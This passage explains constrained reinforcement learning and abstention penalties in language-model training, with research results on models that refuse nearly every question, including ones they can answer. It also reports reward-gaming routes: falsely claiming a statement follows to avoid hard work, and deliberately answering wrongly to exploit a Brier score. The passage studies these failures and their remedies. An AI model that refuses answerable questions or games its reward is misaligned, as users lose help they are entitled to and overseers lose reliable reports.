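Training changes the policy to increase L. It also adjusts λ, now called the multiplier, after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C(π) − d)).

The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while the agent is below it, at a rate set by K. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method converges to the best policy within the budget if it has unlimited data. Between adjustments, though, the agent trains on its ordinary reward minus a fixed penalty of λ times the cost, which can make inaction attractive in the same way.

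The budget can't rule out inaction either, so only the reward encourages a robot to move. A robot that never moves hits nothing, so its cost is zero and it satisfies any budget unless something runs into it.

### How the multiplier overshoots

The hazard route from the first section shows how this can trap a novice. Suppose the designer removes the 10-point collision penalty, counts each collision as a cost of 1 instead, and allows 0.05 collisions per episode. With three hazards, the novice reaches the 10-point goal with probability 0.729 and crashes with probability 0.271, so an attempt is worth

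7.29 − 0.271λ.

Trying is better than holding in place only while λ is below about 27. A novice that always tries exceeds the budget by 0.221 collisions per episode, so each adjustment raises λ by 0.221K. After λ passes 27, the novice takes some time to stop trying, and λ keeps rising in the meantime. Once the novice has stopped, each adjustment lowers λ by only 0.05K. The fall back to 27 can therefore take more than four times as long as the rise above it, and the novice gets no practice during the fall.

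An expert crashes on only 3% of attempts at this route, so it can try every time and stay within the budget. Standing still is therefore only a local optimum. A budget has an advantage over a fixed penalty here, because λ falls to zero if the novice stands still for long enough. Any attempt that happens to reach the goal then earns reward, with nothing subtracted for the failures. This doesn't happen if the budget is zero, because λ then never falls.

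The multiplier doesn't always overshoot by much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a small simulation of a producer with a carbon budget. An unconstrained learner earned 257.8 at a carbon cost of 99.1. A learner with a multiplier earned 178.4 at a carbon cost of 28.4, which was within the budget, and its multiplier overshot only a little.

### Safety Gym and a steadier multiplier

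Ray and colleagues tested the approach in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Three simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each step of unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode. Level 2 environments contain many more hazards than Level 1.

The table compares three constrained methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores the costs. TRPO is an earlier algorithm related to PPO, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty at every update. The first figure in each entry is the return and the second is the cost above the budget, both as percentages of PPO's values.

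| Environments | PPO with multiplier | TRPO with multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 35%, 3% | 51%, 2% | 95%, 76% |
| Level 2 | 13%, 2% | 15%, 1% | 62%, 43% |
| Four-legged robot, both levels | 0%, 2% | 5%, 2% | 55%, 107% |

The multiplier kept costs close to the budget but greatly reduced return, especially where hazards were denser. The four-legged robot learned to move well without a constraint, but its return fell to almost zero when one was added. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained methods struggled to learn safe locomotion. A return near zero doesn't prove that the robot stood still, and without a competent policy that meets the budget, there is no way to tell whether a higher return was possible.

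*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the multiplier's instability to its update rule, which adds up past violations. A controller that reacts only to an accumulated total tends to overshoot and oscillate. Raising K eventually removed the oscillations but also reduced returns, because the multiplier swung between extremes. When the multiplier is very high, the task reward has almost no effect on the policy update.

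Their remedy borrows the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Here I is the accumulated violation, which can't fall below zero, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The first term depends on the current violation, so it starts lowering the multiplier as soon as the cost drops below the budget. The last term raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing, before the agent exceeds the budget. With the first term added, the cost stayed much steadier in tests with the four-legged robot, and returns remained high over a wide range of settings.

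However, those tests used budgets of 50 to 200, compared with 25 in the original benchmark, so the high returns don't show that the multiplier alone caused the four-legged robot's earlier failure. *Saute RL* (2022) later found no significant difference between the PID rule and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both had an average return of 2.91, and the average cost was 13.7 with the PID rule and 16.7 with the ordinary one. But the highest 1% of episode costs were above 83 with the PID rule, compared with 64 with the ordinary one.

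### Recent work on over-cautious agents

Some recent studies keep the safety budget unchanged and give the agent more information. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) first trained an agent to cross a small island without stepping into the water. Stepping into the water incurred a penalty and ended the episode. After early failures, the agent assigned low values to every square, including safe ones, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point. When the researchers also gave it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal.

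In larger tasks, a second network learns to predict how many steps the agent is from an unsafe state, and the agent receives this prediction as an extra observation. On a Safety Gym navigation task with a budget of 10, this raised the average return of agents trained with a PID-controlled multiplier from 2.96 to 7.31 and hardly changed the safety cost during training. Both sets of agents had the same reward and budget, so those without the prediction had probably settled in a local optimum. However, returns varied widely between the five runs, and on a driving task the success rate rose only from 8% to 12%.

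Others change how the agent explores. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose budget limits the average cost of its worst outcomes. In a small maze, the agent could take a short path with a small chance of a very high cost from a guard, or a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. It took neither because, according to McCarthy and colleagues, it overestimated the longer path's cost and could correct that estimate only by going there. They gave the agent a separate exploration policy that assumes high rewards and low costs wherever its estimates are uncertain, and it then found the longer path.

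A third approach changes how strongly each update favours safety. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) considers tasks where the budget has to be zero. When CPO exceeds its budget, it switches to reducing cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward. Suppose an agent can enter a room where one action is unsafe and a safe one earns a reward. The quickest way to reduce cost is to enter the room less often, even though learning the safe action would also remove the danger. The paper proves that in its version of this example, CPO never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start.

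SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the greatest possible reduction in cost (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. The table shows results for a simple robot on a Level 2 navigation task with a zero budget.

| Method | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
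| TRPO with multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO with PID-controlled multiplier | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

The robot earns reward for moving toward the goal, so a negative return means it generally moved away. The hazards in this task don't move by themselves, so a robot that stayed at a safe starting point would have a return and a cost of zero. CPO and the PID method did worse than that on both measures. SB-TRPO made more progress on the task but still violated the constraint in about a third of episodes, so no method in the table came close to meeting the requirement.

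### What the designer still has to choose

Anyone can discuss whether a budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is acceptable, even without knowing how the agent is trained. A penalty of 10 points is hard to judge until someone calculates how much risk it accepts, as with the indifference points for driving rewards. The budget also stays the same when a designer rescales the reward. The multiplier's settings would otherwise need retuning, so Stooke and colleagues added a correction.

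But a meaningful budget may be too strict to learn from. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) found that learning stagnated when its safety threshold was very low and that violations rose steeply when it was higher. *Safety Modulation* (2025) therefore starts with a looser budget and tightens it over the first e_max rounds of training. In round e, up to e_max, the budget is

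d′ = (η − (η − 1)e/e_max)d.

With d = 25, η = 4 and e_max = 100, the budget falls from 100 at the start to 62.5 after 50 rounds and 25 after 100. This works much like a reward curriculum, and the designer has to choose both η and e_max. Permanently loosening the budget works less well. When Wagner and colleagues raised it from 0 to 15 for the older methods, returns on the harder tasks rose modestly and safety clearly worsened.

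In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the multiplier could never fall if the method tolerated no violation. With a tolerance of just 0.0001, the method could recover from excessive early penalties, and the agents earned the highest returns at every budget tested. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes replacing PID with a more elaborate controller, partly because PID needs retuning for each environment.

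A well-tuned fixed penalty can outperform these methods. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of video-game-like tasks, PPO with a fixed cost weight earned the highest return of any method that stayed within the budget on two of the levels. The results depended heavily on the weight, and finding a good one by trial and error took a lot of time and resources.

Some budget methods need the same kind of search. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier so that the penalty can't stop the agent from pursuing the task. The researchers chose the cap by trying eight fixed penalties in each environment and taking the largest one up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return. The cap was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

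## Language models that stop answering when errors are penalised

Training can also penalise a language model for wrong answers. The model can then avoid every penalty by replying "I don't know" to every question, just as an agent penalised for collisions can avoid them by standing still.

The usual reason for penalising errors is to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They trace part of the problem to grading. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always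 guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score answers, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal as penalising errors, giving zero or partial credit for abstaining, and stating the stakes. Researchers have since used the same kind of rule as a training reward, giving +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know".

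If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, giving it is worth

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Answering is worthwhile when the confidence q is above λ/(1 + λ), a threshold known as Chow's rule after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 82% with a penalty of 4.5, and 90% with a penalty of 9. The hazard route in the first section has λ = 1 because the prize and the collision penalty were both 10 points.

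Stating the penalty in the prompt is not enough to make a model abstain when it is unsure. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models of the time questions in arithmetic, medicine and science, with prompts that stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

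### How the reward and the anchor fade together

Training with the penalty does change behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that it can overshoot the threshold and teach a model to refuse everything. In their analysis, the model answers a question with probability p and otherwise abstains, and training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 when p is one half and about −9.2 when p is one in ten thousand.

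The expected score on a question is pm, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the value of answering it. As v rises, the expected score changes at the rate

p(1 − p)m.

A second force is supposed to keep the model near its starting point. Training usually subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much likelier each choice has become and averages this over the new model's own choices. If the original log-odds were v₀, this anchor pulls v back at the rate

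βp(1 − p)(v₀ − v).

Both expressions contain p(1 − p), the factor that Schaul and colleagues found in their simpler learner. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand attempts. When the model rarely answers, the reward has little influence because the model gets hardly any feedback on its answers, and the anchor has little influence because answering has almost no weight in the average.

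The anchor also penalises total refusal only lightly. If the original model answered each question 88% of the time, the KL divergence of total refusal from that model is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points per question, while the penalty for a single wrong answer at λ = 4.5 is more than 200 times as large. Computing the divergence by averaging over the original model's choices instead would make the penalty for total refusal infinite and keep the model answering some of the time, but standard training doesn't compute it this way. The usual bonus for random behaviour doesn't help either, because it fades in the same way as the anchor.

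In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering everything loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal of limited strength. Penalties on hard questions then lower a general tendency to answer, and even a question the model knows well can offset only part of the drop. If each question had its own switch, its log-odds would settle at v₀ + m/β, which with a small β means answering the questions worth answering and refusing the rest.
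- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The first condition is often met on difficult material. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 leaderboard that tests models on factual questions and uses λ = 1. When it launched, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, using short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. Four fifths of the training questions were hard for the model, which answered them correctly 15% to 35% of the time. It answered the rest correctly at least 90% of the time. The researchers made the model begin each reply with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering from the model.

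The model loses 3.1 points on average when it answers a hard question with a 25% success rate, and gains 0.7 when it answers an easy one with a 95% success rate. There are four times as many hard questions as easy ones, so the total incentive to refuse is about 17 times as strong as the incentive to answer.

On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

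A control run shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. Che and colleagues switched off the reward signal from those questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor and the random choices. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repetitions. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradient of the reward (the direction and strength of its push on the model) was zero on a fixed set of questions, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward's gradient had a size of 108.

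The reward ranks the policies correctly. With the example accuracies above, a model that answers only the easy questions scores about 0.15 points per question, one that refuses everything scores 0, and one that answers everything loses about 2.4. Total refusal is therefore a suboptimal policy where training can get stuck. This is hard to notice because the average reward rises from −2.4 to 0 as the model stops answering, and the best of these policies scores only slightly higher. A designer needs to track the share of questions answered as well as the reward.

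The theory predicts that the model can eventually start answering again, because learning slowly favours the questions it can answer correctly. This happened in a single run with a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model. That model also collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it began answering again, and its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so it probably still refused about a third of them. The 1.5B runs did not recover within 8,000 steps.

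These experiments used a training mixture that Che and colleagues had built to meet the first condition. The model had to decide whether to answer before it wrote anything else. The experiments did not test refusals in the model's own words, and all the models came from one family.

### When the algorithm changes the penalty

Many language models are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO. It samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, and Che and colleagues show that this can erase the penalty the designer chose.

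Suppose seven of the eight replies in a group abstain and the penalty is λ = 4.5. If the eighth reply is wrong, the group's average is −0.56 and its standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong reply gets a normalised score of −2.65. A right reply would get +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so any other penalty would give the same two scores. Once answers become this rare, the model learns as if λ were 1, and its confidence threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%.

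On a question with a 60% success rate, training then pushes the model toward refusing when answers are common and toward answering when they are rare. Its answer rate settles near one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it answers and the penalty has little effect. Che and colleagues trained a small decision layer on top of a frozen model and confirmed that the penalty lost its effect. The full-model runs above used an algorithm without this division, so the division can't have caused their collapse.

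If all eight replies in a group abstain, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. When the model answers only one time in a thousand, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some training systems discard such groups and sample new ones. This makes each update more informative but requires more replies, and the expected progress per reply stays the same.

### A race between improving and giving up

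The analysis by Che and colleagues mostly treats the model's accuracy as fixed, but a model that keeps answering also gets better. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with grade-school mathematics problems and a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. Before training, its answers were right 70.1% of the time. Answering breaks even at that accuracy when the penalty is

0.701/(1 − 0.701) = 2.34.

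They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties below and above this critical value.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the critical value) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (4 times) | 90% | At least 99% (both runs) |

At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the average answer lost points at first, yet the trained model still answered 94% of the problems. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this by two competing effects. While the average answer loses points, each update makes the model less likely to answer, but training on the answers it still gives makes it more accurate. In this run, accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still answering often, and from then on the average answer gained points.

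At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of 90%. The model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80, so it got no more practice. The same loss of exploration traps the novice on the hazard route.

Accuracy also rose to 79% at the lowest penalty, where the model attempted nearly every problem, so skipping hard problems can't be the main reason for the improvement.

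At the highest penalty, the model refused even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering only those would almost certainly have earned a positive score, so this collapse was also a trap. The refusals suggest that the decision to answer is largely shared between problems, as Che and colleagues' second condition requires.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the role of improvement more directly on a logic task in which the model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The model earned a fixed reward for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof, but earned a reward for saying that it didn't only if it also correctly listed everything that did follow. It could therefore safely avoid the difficult work by falsely claiming that the statement followed.

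In some runs, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Attempts therefore earned the same average reward at the start under both schemes, but under the lottery the model could not increase that reward by getting better at the problems. The researchers compared nine pairs of runs in which attempts were initially rewarded less than the false claim. With the checker, five runs ended with the model still attempting most problems, two were undecided, and two had collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

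### Penalties that taught models when to abstain

Other researchers used the same scoring rule and got models that abstain selectively. Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a 1.7B-parameter model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones.

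At a higher penalty of λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, it ended up refusing everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise at λ = 10 as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the race could explain both results, with accuracy rising just in time to prevent collapse at λ = 10 and too late at λ = 20. The lottery test could help settle the question, but neither group ran it on these puzzles.

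When tested with a penalty of 20 points per wrong answer, the model trained at λ = 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for refusing everything. The reward at λ = 20 therefore favoured answering selectively, and the model trained on it had missed a much better policy.

The approach also worked on competition mathematics with a 4B model. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Abstentions can be useful because another model can then try the problem. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each of the logic puzzles to the most cautious model first, then passed it from model to model until one answered. This gave 88.1% correct answers with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle.

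Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers to factual questions. Before training, an 8B Llama model with access to retrieved documents got 43.5% of the questions in one benchmark wrong and 48.8% right. After training, it got 19.4% wrong and 56.6% right, and abstained on the remaining 24%. When they gave abstentions the same score as wrong answers, the model almost stopped abstaining and got 39.5% wrong.

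With λ = 1, a group's average reward is above zero when correct replies outnumber wrong ones, so abstaining scores below average in that case and above average when wrong replies outnumber correct ones. The same reward can therefore encourage abstaining on one question and discourage it on another. Wei and colleagues saw abstentions rise during training in groups with no correct replies and fall in groups with at least one correct reply.

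The table compares the accuracy each penalty requires with how often the model's answers were right without penalty training. The second figure comes from the model trained at λ = 0 for the logic puzzles, and from the model before training for the other tasks.

| Study and task | Penalty | Accuracy needed | Accuracy without penalty training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, facts with documents | 1 | 50% | 53% | Abstained on 24% |
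| Wei and colleagues, facts without documents (7B Qwen) | 1 | 50% | 39% | Abstained on 66% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, logic puzzles | 5 | 83% | 84% | Abstained selectively |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, logic puzzles | 10 | 91% | 84% | Nearly collapsed, then recovered |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, logic puzzles | 20 | 95% | 84% | Refused everything |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, mathematics | 2.93 | 75% | 70% | Answered 94% |
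| Bottman and Oblomkov, mathematics | 9.38 | 90% | 70% | Refused at least 99% |
| Che and colleagues, facts | 4.5 | 82% | Under 50% | Refused nearly everything |

Models generally kept answering when they were already accurate enough, or could become so with a little practice. Che and colleagues give this as one reason TruthRL didn't collapse, since curated questions or retrieved documents may have made answering better on average than not answering. They add that with a penalty of 1, there is no designed threshold for dividing by the standard deviation to distort.

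The second row of the table is harder to explain. Without documents, the Qwen model's answers to the test questions were right only 39% of the time, below the required 50%. If the training questions were similarly hard, answering all of them lost points. Yet the trained model answered a third of the questions, and three quarters of those answers were correct.

The size of the penalty may account for the difference. Answering a question that the model always gets right gains 1 point, whatever λ is, while answering one that it always gets wrong loses λ points. With a penalty of 1, one known question can offset the pressure to stop answering that comes from one unknown question, but with a penalty of 20 it takes 20 known questions. A high penalty therefore makes it much more likely that training on hard questions will also stop the model from answering easy ones.

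The models also differed in when they chose whether to answer. Che and colleagues' model had to choose before writing anything, while the puzzle model could reason first and abstain if it ran into difficulties. Reasoning first probably helps a model separate easy questions from hard ones, but it isn't enough to prevent collapse. The mathematics model gave its answer or refusal on the final line of its reply and still collapsed at the highest penalty.

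Refusing nearly everything can also be close to the best policy. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the same Qwen model, working without documents, got 7.9% right and 76.7% wrong before training. After training, it abstained on 91% of questions, got 3.6% right and got 5.3% wrong. Its score was slightly below the zero it would have received for refusing every question.

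### Training confidence separately from answering

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question, and a separate output reports its confidence c. The report earns

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a form of the Brier score, and its expected value is highest when c equals the true chance q of being correct. The push on the report is 2(q − c), which doesn't contain the factor p(1 − p), so it stays strong as long as the report is wrong. After training, the designer withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below λ/(1 + λ).

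The Brier score has its own degenerate solution when used alone. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns an average of 0.79, but it could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of 2 points for each correct answer, which raises the average for the honest attempt to 1.39, while deliberate failure still earns 1. Any reward above 1 point is enough to favour accuracy.

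The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% over three runs on the mixture that had caused the collapse. The share of easy questions for which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7B model reached 98% in a single run. The 1.5B model would still have withheld many correct answers because its confidence reports were too imprecise.

The researchers used a simple trained layer to read confidence from the model's internal activity. They did not test confidence stated in words, and they cite evidence that it tracks a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, at every penalty above zero, Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence. The two results concern different kinds of report, so the advantage of reporting confidence separately may depend on how the designer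 obtains it.

A separate report has the practical advantage that the designer can change the threshold after training. Mohamadi and colleagues had to train a new model for each penalty. When they trained one model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

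### Changing the payoffs during training

Bottman and Oblomkov keep the option to give up but change the reward for using it. Their schedule, "generous, then cut", starts with a reward under which attempts score higher on average than giving up. The designer switches to the intended reward once the model succeeds often enough for this to be true under that reward too. This resembles the reward curricula for walking robots, with a measured success rate determining when to switch.

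They tested the schedule only on the logic task. In the harder version, a preliminary phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. After the switch, the model kept attempting at least 67% of the relevant problems in all three runs and finished at 78% to 82%. When they used the intended reward from the start, attempts fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to between 20% and 47%.

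For abstention, the equivalent is to start with a low penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. In the mathematics experiments, accuracy reached about 79% with the lowest penalty. At that accuracy, answering every problem would score better than abstaining as long as the penalty stayed below 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8. A penalty of 9.38 requires 90% accuracy, so the model would have to know which problems to refuse, and the schedule doesn't teach it that.

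Rewards that are too large can also cause errors. In another experiment, models had to decide whether programs contained bugs. When the average reward for finding a bug was three times that for calling a program correct, the models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. If the penalty for wrong answers is too small, a model might similarly learn to answer questions that it should refuse.

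A third group of methods adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. Bottman and Oblomkov describe several from 2026. KARL has an exploration stage before the stage that calibrates abstention, because its designers found that a fixed three-way reward made early refusals persist. AWA-RL adjusts the abstention reward to training progress. A method by Arora and colleagues keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate.

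Suppose this multiple is 0.8, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. When the model succeeds 30% of the time, abstaining earns 0.24 and attempting earns 0.3 on average, so the model keeps practising. When it succeeds 90% of the time, abstaining earns 0.72. To maximise its reward, the model should abstain only on questions where its chance of success is below 24% in the first case and below 72% in the second. The reward never favours refusing everything, but the threshold depends on the model's skill and not on how much harm a wrong answer does. If errors are harmful enough to call for 90% confidence, the designer still has to impose that requirement separately.
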